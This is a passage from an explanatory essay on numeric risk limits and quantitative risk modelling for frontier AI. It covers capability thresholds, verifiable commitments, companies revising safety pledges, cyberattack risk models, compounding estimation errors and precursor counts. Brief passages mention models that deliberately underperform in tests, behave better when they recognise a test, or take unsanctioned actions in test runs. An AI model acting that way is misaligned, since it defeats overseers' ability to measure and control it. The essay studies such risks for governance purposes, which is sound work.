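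Responsibility for the harm is harder to define. One legal test is whether the harm would have happened without the model. If two companies' models offer equally good help to a terrorist, the terrorist could have used either one, so neither model is responsible under this test and neither company's estimate includes the attack. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues prefer to limit the risk that a model adds. But they see a problem with letting a company count its rivals' expected models as part of the background, because every company could then justify being reckless on the grounds that the others will be.

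The Frontier Model Forum describes a slower version of the same problem, which it calls "risk creep". Each new model adds too little risk to exceed a limit on added risk, then becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Fixing the baseline at, say, the 2023 level avoids this, but it may put a careful company at a disadvantage if others proceed with weaker safeguards.

### From a risk limit to capability thresholds

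In 2024, AI companies were starting to adopt capability thresholds, but their policies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and ignored how likely that was. That year, *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, by Koessler and colleagues, proposed using a risk limit to set these thresholds. A company first states the limit, then builds a risk model that traces the paths from an AI system's abilities to the harm. Finally, it works out which abilities would push the risk above the limit and which safeguards would bring it back down.

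Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company limits the added risk of a mass-casualty biological attack to one in 10,000 per year. It expects one attempt every ten years by a group capable of using its model. Without safeguards, the model may then raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If safeguards keep nine out of ten such groups from using the model, it may raise the chance by up to one percentage point. The company therefore sets one capability threshold where it judges that a model's biological skill adds 0.1 percentage points, and requires the safeguards for any model above it. It sets a second threshold where the skill adds one percentage point, and does not release a model above that one without better safeguards. After that, its testers only have to measure the model's biological skill.

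A company could also estimate the risk of each new model and compare it with the limit directly, as most other industries do. Koessler and colleagues accept this as an extra check in case the capability thresholds miss something or become outdated, but they want companies to rely mainly on the thresholds because capability tests are much less uncertain than estimates of harm.

Their first argument for having a risk limit is that it concerns the harm itself, while an ability is only a sign of danger and may turn out to be harmless. A limit stated in deaths or dollars also lets a company treat different dangers consistently. If it chose thresholds for hacking and biology separately, it might accept very different levels of risk without anyone noticing. Once a company has tied a decision to its risk estimate, it can't easily ignore the estimate or declare it acceptable after seeing it. A limit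 also leaves companies free to find better safeguards, whereas a rule that prescribes today's safeguards may soon be out of date.

The main argument against a limit is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Data on past incidents is scarce, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have the intelligence on malicious groups and on society's weak points. A limit also rewards a company for producing a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues worry that the method would give such an estimate "an added veneer of plausibility". NASA's managers had a similar incentive to put the Shuttle's risk at one in 100,000.

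AI also has so many uses that no developer can foresee all the consequences, let alone take responsibility for them. Koessler and colleagues answer that the law faces this problem whenever it assigns blame, and that regulators can specify which effects count. Choosing the limit also means judging how much a human life is worth and how much future generations matter. They reply that companies already make these judgments implicitly whenever they release a model.

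Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues conclude that for now a risk limit should inform decisions without determining them. This is sensible when the evidence is weak, but it makes a limit much less useful as a commitment. If a company's estimate is one in 4,000, above its limit, and it releases the model anyway, it can say that it took the limit into account. Koessler and colleagues also suggest a middle course, in which a company whose estimate exceeds the limit must notify its board or a regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. An outsider can at least find out whether the regulator was notified.

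### A promise that outsiders can check

Suppose a company promises to keep the yearly probability of a catastrophe from its models below one in 10,000. Even a human lifetime without a catastrophe would not show whether the company had kept this promise.

Suppose instead that the company promises to have an independent panel estimate each model's risk by a published method, to publish the result, and to withhold the model unless the estimate is below one in 10,000. Outsiders with access to the records can detect if the company breaks this promise by departing from the method, hiding the estimate or releasing a model that failed. Because the promise concerns the estimate rather than the true risk, releasing a model with an estimate of one in 4,000 breaks it even if the true risk is one in a million. A catastrophe after an estimate of one in 20,000 doesn't by itself mean the company broke it.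 American reactor goals already work in much the same way, since they apply to calculated estimates. Aircraft certifiers check how developers build software without asking for a failure probability.

Such a promise has to specify in advance the event, the period, the baseline, the membership of the panel and which figure counts if the panel gives a range. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that in standard risk management, organisations set their criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, before they identify or analyse any risks. They find that emerging practice in frontier AI is often out of step with established frameworks, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. A panel asked for the total risk would have to draw up that list first.

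A company could make a similar promise without a number, for example to release a model only when its safeguards are adequate. But then the company decides what "adequate" means after it has seen the test results. If the limit is one in 10,000, anyone can see that an estimate of one in 4,000 exceeds it. Making the estimate still takes judgment, but critics can examine the estimate.

Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their review, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI at the field's current level of understanding. They expect critics to dispute any figure a company publishes, and they consider this one of the main reasons to publish one. Anthropic's policy of March 2025, for example, made no commitments about highly persuasive AI because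 the company did not yet understand the danger well enough. They object that poor understanding is no reason to leave a danger out. A well-supported claim that the risk was below some stated percentage would have justified the omission, and outsiders could have tested the support.

### Following the procedure while the risk is high

A company can do everything it promised and still run a high risk. In the biological example, suppose that groups attempt an attack once a year instead of once in ten years. A model just below either threshold would then carry ten times the risk that the limit allows, and an inspector would still find that the company had kept its promise.

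Collman and colleagues point out that a test shows only what the testers managed to get a model to do, so it gives a lower bound on the model's abilities. Users may later get more out of the model, and a highly capable model might deliberately underperform in a test. Unless assessors correct for these problems, estimates that start from test results will be too low.

Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in more outside assessors and breaking the risk into stages. Separate people could estimate how much a model helps with devising a biological weapon, acquiring the ingredients, scaling up production, formulating the agent and releasing it. None of them would know the total, so they would find it harder to aim for a figure below the limit. But small errors in the same direction multiply. Suppose the risk is the product of five probabilities, one for each stage, and each should be 25%. The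 total is then about one in 1,000. If every assessor says 15%, the total is about one in 13,000 and the model passes.

A regulator could guard against errors by making its own estimate, which Koessler and colleagues think may be necessary. It could also score the panel's predictions of lesser events, since a few hundred predictions can reveal a hundredfold understatement. Or it could require a margin. If it believes estimates may be 100 times too low, it can keep the risk below one in 10,000 by requiring an estimate below one in a million. British nuclear regulators similarly use two figures a hundredfold apart. They consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between such limits, operators in many industries must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are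 worth.

This objection refutes the claim that keeping the commitment proves the risk is low. The limit is still meaningful, because the company could have broken its promise and outsiders could have found out. Whether the commitment does any good depends on whether the estimates tend to be higher for more dangerous models, and they can be inaccurate and still do that. A tenfold error about the number of attempts affects every model equally, so the thresholds would still stop a more skilled model before a less skilled one. The commitment would do harm if a passing estimate persuaded a government to drop other precautions.

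### Rewriting the limit

A company can also change a limit it has imposed on itself. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to plan for a pause in training more powerful models and to manage its finances so that it could afford one. Collman and colleagues found that the March 2025 version no longer included this promise, although it still committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not put the required safeguards in place. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause too. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

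The pledge did not involve a probability, but a limit of one in 10,000 in the same document would have been just as easy to delete. Readers could at least see what Anthropic had changed, because the earlier versions stated definite duties. If the company had promised only to keep risk acceptable, it could have changed its behaviour without changing the text. A company that has stopped planning for a pause will find it harder to pause, so the loss of the first promise was a warning that the second might go too.

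Other policies let a company adopt weaker safeguards than people had expected without breaking its commitment. OpenAI's allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival has released a similarly capable system without comparable protection, according to the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI must first confirm that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. An outsider can check the announcement, and perhaps the comparison with the rival, but confirming the effect on overall risk would take the kind of estimate that the policy does not require. Google's policy is looser, and the company's adoption of its own measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

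Competition makes companies likely to change their thresholds. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece from September 2026, nine of the 12 leading AI companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competitive pressure grew. Some of these changes may have been reasonable, since companies should sometimes revise their thresholds as they learn more about a danger. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is justified when a company makes it just as one of its models is about to cross the threshold.

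A commitment device works only if changing the rule is difficult or slow. A company could promise that any new limit will apply only to models whose training starts after the change, and that it will publish each estimate alongside both the old and new limits. It could still raise the limit, but the new limit would not apply to a model that had just failed the old one. Again, only its reputation would hold it to that promise. Koessler and colleagues prefer regulators to set the limits, because the harm would fall mostly on people outside the company. Governments change their rules too, but usually through a public procedure, and the company that wants the change does not have the final say.

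### What companies and governments have promised so far

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. Each company could define its thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other means. Outsiders can check whether a company has published thresholds, but nobody can check whether those thresholds keep risk below a given level, because the commitments do not specify one.

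Most companies based their thresholds on capabilities rather than risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls risk limits "currently challenging to implement" in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), largely for the reasons that Koessler and colleagues give. It contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators rely on empirical data and well-understood failures. Regulators do rely on these for pumps and wiring, but not for flight software. The Forum says risk limits may offer a more direct basis for decisions if risk estimates become robust.

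The resulting policies do not state how much risk is too much. Collman and colleagues reviewed the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions up to March 2025. None gave an acceptable level of remaining risk or described a process for assigning probabilities. Under OpenAI's later policy, the test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An outsider can learn which abilities trigger more safeguards and what the company says its tests found, but has no figure to compare the results with.

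The EU's AI Act requires developers' measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose AI to reflect the severity and probability of those risks. The EU's Code of Practice for such models, published in 2025, asks signatories to estimate both. They may express their estimates in numbers or words, and they set their own criteria for accepting a risk. They report to the European Commission's AI Office, which can therefore check more than the public can. The Act does not supply a common standard. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* finds no specific method for calculating risk in the Commission's impact assessment or its 2025 guidelines.

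Some companies rate the risk in words. Anthropic changed one such rating from "very low" in July 2026 to "low" in September. An outsider can see that the company now considers the risk higher, but not whether it has doubled or grown a hundredfold. A limit of one in 10,000 would still hold if "low" means less than one in 100,000, but might not if it includes one in 1,000. An outsider also can't tell from the word at which rating the company would stop.

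| Commitment | What the company settles in advance | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | That it will publish thresholds of its own choosing | Whether it published them |
| Capability thresholds | Which abilities require more safeguards | Reported test results and announced safeguards |
| EU Code of Practice | That it will estimate each systemic risk and apply its own criteria | The AI Office can read the estimate and the criteria; the public sees less |
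| Verbal risk rating | Little, unless a rating triggers an action | Whether the word changed |
| Numeric limit with a fixed method | The method, the limit and the decision that follows | Whether the company carried out each step |

The arrangements in the upper rows of the table depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose, but that may be starting to change. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on industry and government to slow the pace of frontier AI together. Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match that, the news agency ANI reported. Evaluators with that access could check whether a company had followed its own method and reported the results honestly. To judge whether a model should have been released, they would also need the company or a regulator to specify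 what result would count as a failure.

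## Quantitative models of AI risk and the parts that can be checked

Since 2025, researchers have published several methods for estimating harm from evidence about an AI system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the general method. Analysts first build scenarios that trace the steps from a hazard, such as an AI system's skill at hacking, to a harm. They then estimate how likely each scenario is and how much harm it would do. Touzet and colleagues find that most published estimates measure only what AI systems can do, and that the rest tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another.

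### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. They worked in six steps:

1. Choose a representative set of scenarios.
2. Describe each as a product of four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does.
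3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Choose benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) that indicate how much help an AI system could give.
5. Estimate how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system with a given benchmark result.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation that carries the uncertainty through to the total.

Murray and colleagues asked a panel of human experts about only one of the nine scenarios, in which a criminal group of about ten professionals attacks a company of 75 to 250 employees with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. To estimate the number of such groups, they started from about 700 affiliates of the main ransomware operators. They assumed that a third were groups of the right kind and that 40% of those attacked companies of this size, then applied two more assumed fractions.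 That left about ten groups, with a plausible range of one to 40.

They thought each group made about 200 attempts a year, with a range from 75 to 500, and that roughly 10% succeeded. At those rates, ten groups would succeed about 200 times a year. The total falls to about eight if both factors are at the low end of their ranges and rises to 2,000 if both are at the high end. Both are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but the estimate for this frequent crime is already uncertain before AI is considered.

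The estimate of 200 attempts is a compromise among three others. A team of ten could probably handle about 150 a year. Records of past crimes suggested about 35 successes per group, which implies 350 attempts at a 10% success rate. An estimate based on how much income a group needs gave 400. Errors in a chain sometimes cancel when one estimate is derived from another. If the true success rate were 5%, the estimate from crime records would be 700 attempts instead of 350, but the number of successful attacks would still be 35.

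To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. Each expert imagined an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task and every easier one. For each factor, they then gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Each expert gave 50 sets of answers. The experts then discussed their reasons in a session led by superforecasters and answered again.

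The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew with task difficulty. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert gave a value three times lower than the figure without AI, apparently having ignored that baseline. Murray and colleagues point out that the whole group might be far from the truth.

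For the other eight scenarios, the study replaced the panel with a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answering as five different experts. In the ransomware scenario, where the study compared the two methods, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'.

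In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the estimated risk. In the other two it fell, partly because the simulated experts predicted that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers, and partly because of how they expressed uncertainty. The simulation calculates the average of a quantity such as the number of attackers as (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. With values of 1, 10 and 40, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 5 and 15, the average drops to 10. The estimated risk then falls by about a quarter without any prediction that attacks will become rarer. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions yet.

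The models produce an expected yearly loss in dollars, so even better figures would not show whether the world meets a limit of one in 10,000. An expected loss of $200 million could mean 200 attacks that cost a million dollars each, or a one in 10,000 chance of a single attack that costs $2 trillion. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling rare, extreme losses separately, and acknowledge that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

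Unprecedented attacks are a more basic problem for the method, which mostly estimates how much AI multiplies an existing danger. If a kind of attack never happens without AI, its starting rate is zero, and so is any multiple of that rate, so someone has to supply absolute numbers instead. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, classifies loss of control over AI as unprecedented by definition and concludes that early models of such dangers must rely heavily on expert judgment.

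### Networks and report cards

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Krystal Jackson and colleagues propose starting with a stated threshold and calculating the probability that a threat crosses it. That probability could then trigger an audit or a pause in deployment. The threshold might be based on the harm in California's 2025 law on frontier AI, which concerns events that kill more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage.

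Their tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each variable to those it influences. Each variable has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. Murray and colleagues also draw their models as Bayesian networks, but each model follows a single chain of attack and leaves out how defenders might respond. Jackson's network includes defences as variables, so better defences lower the estimated risk. But the tables grow quickly as causes are added. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024, most of which experts would have to guess. A standard network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other.

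In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues adapt the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that nuclear engineers use. Engineers can list most of the parts of a reactor that might fail, but no such list exists for a general-purpose AI system. Assessors therefore examine four types of feature: the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the parts of society it could affect. For each, they ask how competence or incompetence could lead to harm. They use a workbook to trace paths from features to harms and from harms back to features.

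Of the three methods, this one involves the most systematic search for dangers nobody has thought of. It produces a report card with bands of risk and the assessors' assumptions. Bands reflect the quality of the evidence better than exact figures do, but a band that contains the limit doesn't show whether the risk is above or below it. A regulator could avoid this by setting the limit at the edge of a band, but assessors who were unsure would then have a reason to choose the lower band.

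### Five steps and a 243-fold error

Suppose one group a year attempts a catastrophic attack with the help of AI, and the attack needs five steps. Analysts give each step a 10% chance of success. Multiplying the five chances gives an annual risk of one in 100,000, well within a limit of one in 10,000. If the true chance of each step is 30%, each estimate is too low by a factor of three, but the errors multiply to a factor of 3⁵, or 243. The true annual risk is then about one in 410, which is 24 times the limit.

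Errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If each of five estimates were equally likely to be three times too high or three times too low, independently of the others, their product would be wrong by a factor of 3 in 62.5% of cases, by 27 in about 31%, and by 243 in only 6%. But people who estimate the steps of one scenario usually share information and ways of thinking. If they underestimate the pace of AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts apparently did, they will probably underestimate every step that AI makes easier.

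The result can be just as wrong when the estimate for each step is exactly right. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system has a general talent for this kind of attack. With the talent, each step succeeds 55% of the time, and without it 5% of the time. Each step considered alone then has a 10% chance of success, since 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%. Multiplying the five 10% chances gives one in 100,000, but the actual chance that all five steps succeed is about one in 200, almost all of it from the case where the system has the talent (0.1 × 0.55⁵).

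| Five-step attack, one attempt a year | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Each step 10%, independent | 1 in 100,000 |
| Each step 30%, independent | 1 in 410 |
| Each step 10%, all dependent on one talent | 1 in 200 |

Such a general talent is plausible. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that AI capabilities tend to rise together, so a system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at avoiding detection. They report that most current risk models nevertheless assume their inputs are independent, partly because the number of possible dependencies grows so fast, from ten pairs among five inputs to 45 among ten.

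Murray and colleagues partly address this by asking experts for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. The product is correct if experts take that to mean that all the earlier steps succeeded, but some of the dependence is lost if they consider only the step immediately before. In the example, a step has a 32.5% chance given success in the one before it, so the estimate for the whole chain is about one in 900 instead of one in 200. Asking experts about a system with a known benchmark score also helps, provided that they can tell from the score whether the system has the talent.

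### Testing a model that has no outcomes

An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods. For AI catastrophes, the workshop paper describes a dilemma. Nobody can show that a risk model is valid without comparing its predictions with outcomes, but the purpose of the model is to help people avoid those outcomes. The participants did not resolve this, though they suggested several partial remedies. (The paper's authors include people who developed each of the three methods above, so they have a stake in the question, but they are frank about the weaknesses.)

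Sensitivity analysis changes an input within its plausible range to see how much the result moves. If the result hardly moves, an error in that input matters little. The usual practice of changing one input at a time can mislead. In the five-step example with independent steps, raising one step from 10% to 30% gives one in 33,000, and raising any two gives one in 11,000. Both are within the limit, but raising three gives one in 3,700, which exceeds it. An analyst who changed only one step at a time would therefore report that the result was safely within the limit, when it depended on at least three of the five estimates being roughly right.

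Analysts can also check whether the ranking of the inputs stays the same when different experts supply the numbers. Murray and colleagues rank the inputs using Shapley values, which divide the credit for a total among the factors that produced it. If AI doubles the number of attackers and quadruples the attempts each one makes, the risk rises eightfold, and the attempts get two-thirds of the credit because they account for two of the three doublings. A stable ranking suggests that the model is coherent, and defenders can use it to decide what to fix first. It does not show whether a limit is being met, because a model whose totals are all 100 times too low gives the same ranking as a correct one.

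The remedy closest to an ordinary experiment is to test single steps of a risk model. Developers and evaluators already run uplift studies, which measure how much better novices do at a task when they have an AI system. Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises novices' success at one step from 10% to 20%. A trial with about 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Directly supporting a limit of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without an event, which researchers cannot run for a catastrophe.

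Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic study of elite state hackers attacking espionage targets, and that these trials measure only AI systems that already exist. Testing each step separately would also miss the dependence between steps. In the example with the hidden talent, researchers who tested each step across many AI systems would find a 10% success rate at every step, and might conclude that the risk was 500 times lower than it is. To detect the dependence, they would have to test whether the same systems succeed at all the steps.

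The last remedy is to run several models side by side, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models built on different assumptions increases confidence, and that disagreement shows which assumptions matter. The same precaution may reduce risk most in two models with very different totals. When weather forecasters combine models, they give more weight to those with better predictive records. No such records exist for AI catastrophes, so the weights would also be a judgment. With equal weights, the highest estimate would largely determine the average.

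Participants also wanted analysts to record every assumption and its evidence, and to revise the model when something undermines an assumption, such as a much more capable AI system or a new kind of attack. An outsider could check whether a company had done this. Some thought developers should build the basic risk model and independent evaluators, who do not also sell services to the developer, should challenge it.

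### Scenarios that nobody modelled

All these checks cover only scenarios that somebody has written down. Jackson and colleagues warn that many current methods may produce only lower bounds on risk, because those methods consider only a fraction of the ways harm could happen. A lower bound can help compare precautions, but a regulator who wants assurance of safety needs an upper bound.

A partial model with accurate estimates can show that a risk limit has been broken but not that it has been met. Suppose the limit is one in 10,000 per year and nine scenarios together give a risk of one in 12,000. The total is within the limit, but omitted scenarios that add more than one in 60,000 would push it over. If the nine scenarios instead gave one in 5,000, the limit would be broken whatever the omitted scenarios added. Real estimates may be too high, however. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers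 get around every safeguard and that defenders do not adapt, and both assumptions raise their figures. A partial model gives a lower bound on total risk only if it does not overestimate the combined risk of the scenarios it covers.

### Precursor events

A precursor event is a lesser incident that completes some of the steps leading to a catastrophe, such as the erosion of the Space Shuttle's O-rings. Precursors are more frequent than catastrophes, so they can be counted even when the catastrophe has never happened. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, reported unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is about 8%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4% to 15%.

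The count helps estimate one step of a loss-of-control scenario, the chance that an AI system does something it has no permission to do when a situation like the test arises. It does not measure how often such situations arise in real use, whether anyone would notice and stop the system, or how often an unsanctioned action leads to serious harm. Suppose a deployed system meets such situations 1,000 times a year, and one unsanctioned action in a million causes a catastrophe. At the measured frequency, the yearly risk is about one in 12,000. If one unsanctioned action in 100,000 causes a catastrophe, the risk is about one in 1,200. The count narrows the chance of an unsanctioned action to within about a factor of four, but the estimate of how often such an action causes a catastrophe could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and that estimate determines whether the system meets a numeric limit.

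Test conditions make even the measured step uncertain. Testers often choose situations likely to provoke bad behaviour, so the measured frequency is higher than in ordinary use. An AI system that recognises a test may behave better, which lowers the measured frequency. Repeated runs of similar tasks also provide less information than the same number of unrelated tasks, so the true uncertainty may be wider than the interval above.

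Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on the share of tests that a system passed or failed. They recommend calling such a result an observed frequency and not a probability. They also suggest multiplying it by how common the tested kind of request is in real use. In their data, the language model Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 2.2% of requests related to self-harm and 19.4% of those related to violence or extremism, a ninefold difference. But the second kind was also about 16 times more common in real conversations. The adjusted figures are one in 90,000 queries and one in 650, a difference of about 140 times. (Their table gives a higher figure for violence, which does not match its own inputs.)

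Precursor counts are more useful for refuting a claim about one step than for establishing the total risk. If a developer had used a risk model to estimate a 1% chance of unsanctioned actions per run under the same conditions, the probability of seeing them in ten or more of 122 independent runs would be less than one in a million. After such a result, the developer would have to raise its estimate or explain why the test did not apply. As with the O-rings, it would be best to decide in advance what count would require this response.

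Such counts could also come from near misses, but Jackson and colleagues say that those involving AI are poorly documented. Workshop participants suggested a neutral body to which AI companies could report them, modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which was set up because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. They also favoured legal protection for companies that report in good faith. Without it, companies that expect to suffer for reporting have a reason to keep quiet, so a low count might only mean that few reported.

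### Continually updated risk budgets

A count from one month can be out of date by the next because developers change their systems and users find new uses for them. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose to estimate risk continually while a system operates. They define risk as the expected harm over a stated period and divide it among three sources: the system's data, its hardware, and its models and algorithms. A risk budget sets an acceptable limit for each source.

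A monitoring program predicts how the AI system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. When the two differ, it infers which of the three sources might be responsible, updates its estimates and predicts again. If the estimated risk from a source is too high, the program changes how the system uses its data, hardware or models. Banerjee and Raju prove that the program keeps risk within the budget under stated assumptions.

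The program constantly predicts behaviour, so anyone with its records could score those predictions and discover within days if they were poor. The risk estimates are harder to check. Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the program does not directly observe the risk, the size of possible harms or their probabilities. It infers hidden risk states from behaviour, starting from prior ratings of the three sources, and they acknowledge that behaviour alone cannot determine how much each source contributes.

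Surprise is also an imperfect sign of danger, because a harmless change, such as a system answering in a new language, would produce surprise, while dangerous behaviour that had always been present would not. Records that link behaviour to its causes can improve the estimates, but no such records exist for a catastrophe that has never happened. Two versions of the program could predict a system's behaviour equally well but put the yearly probability of catastrophe at one in 100,000 and one in 1,000, and watching the system behave normally would never show which was right.
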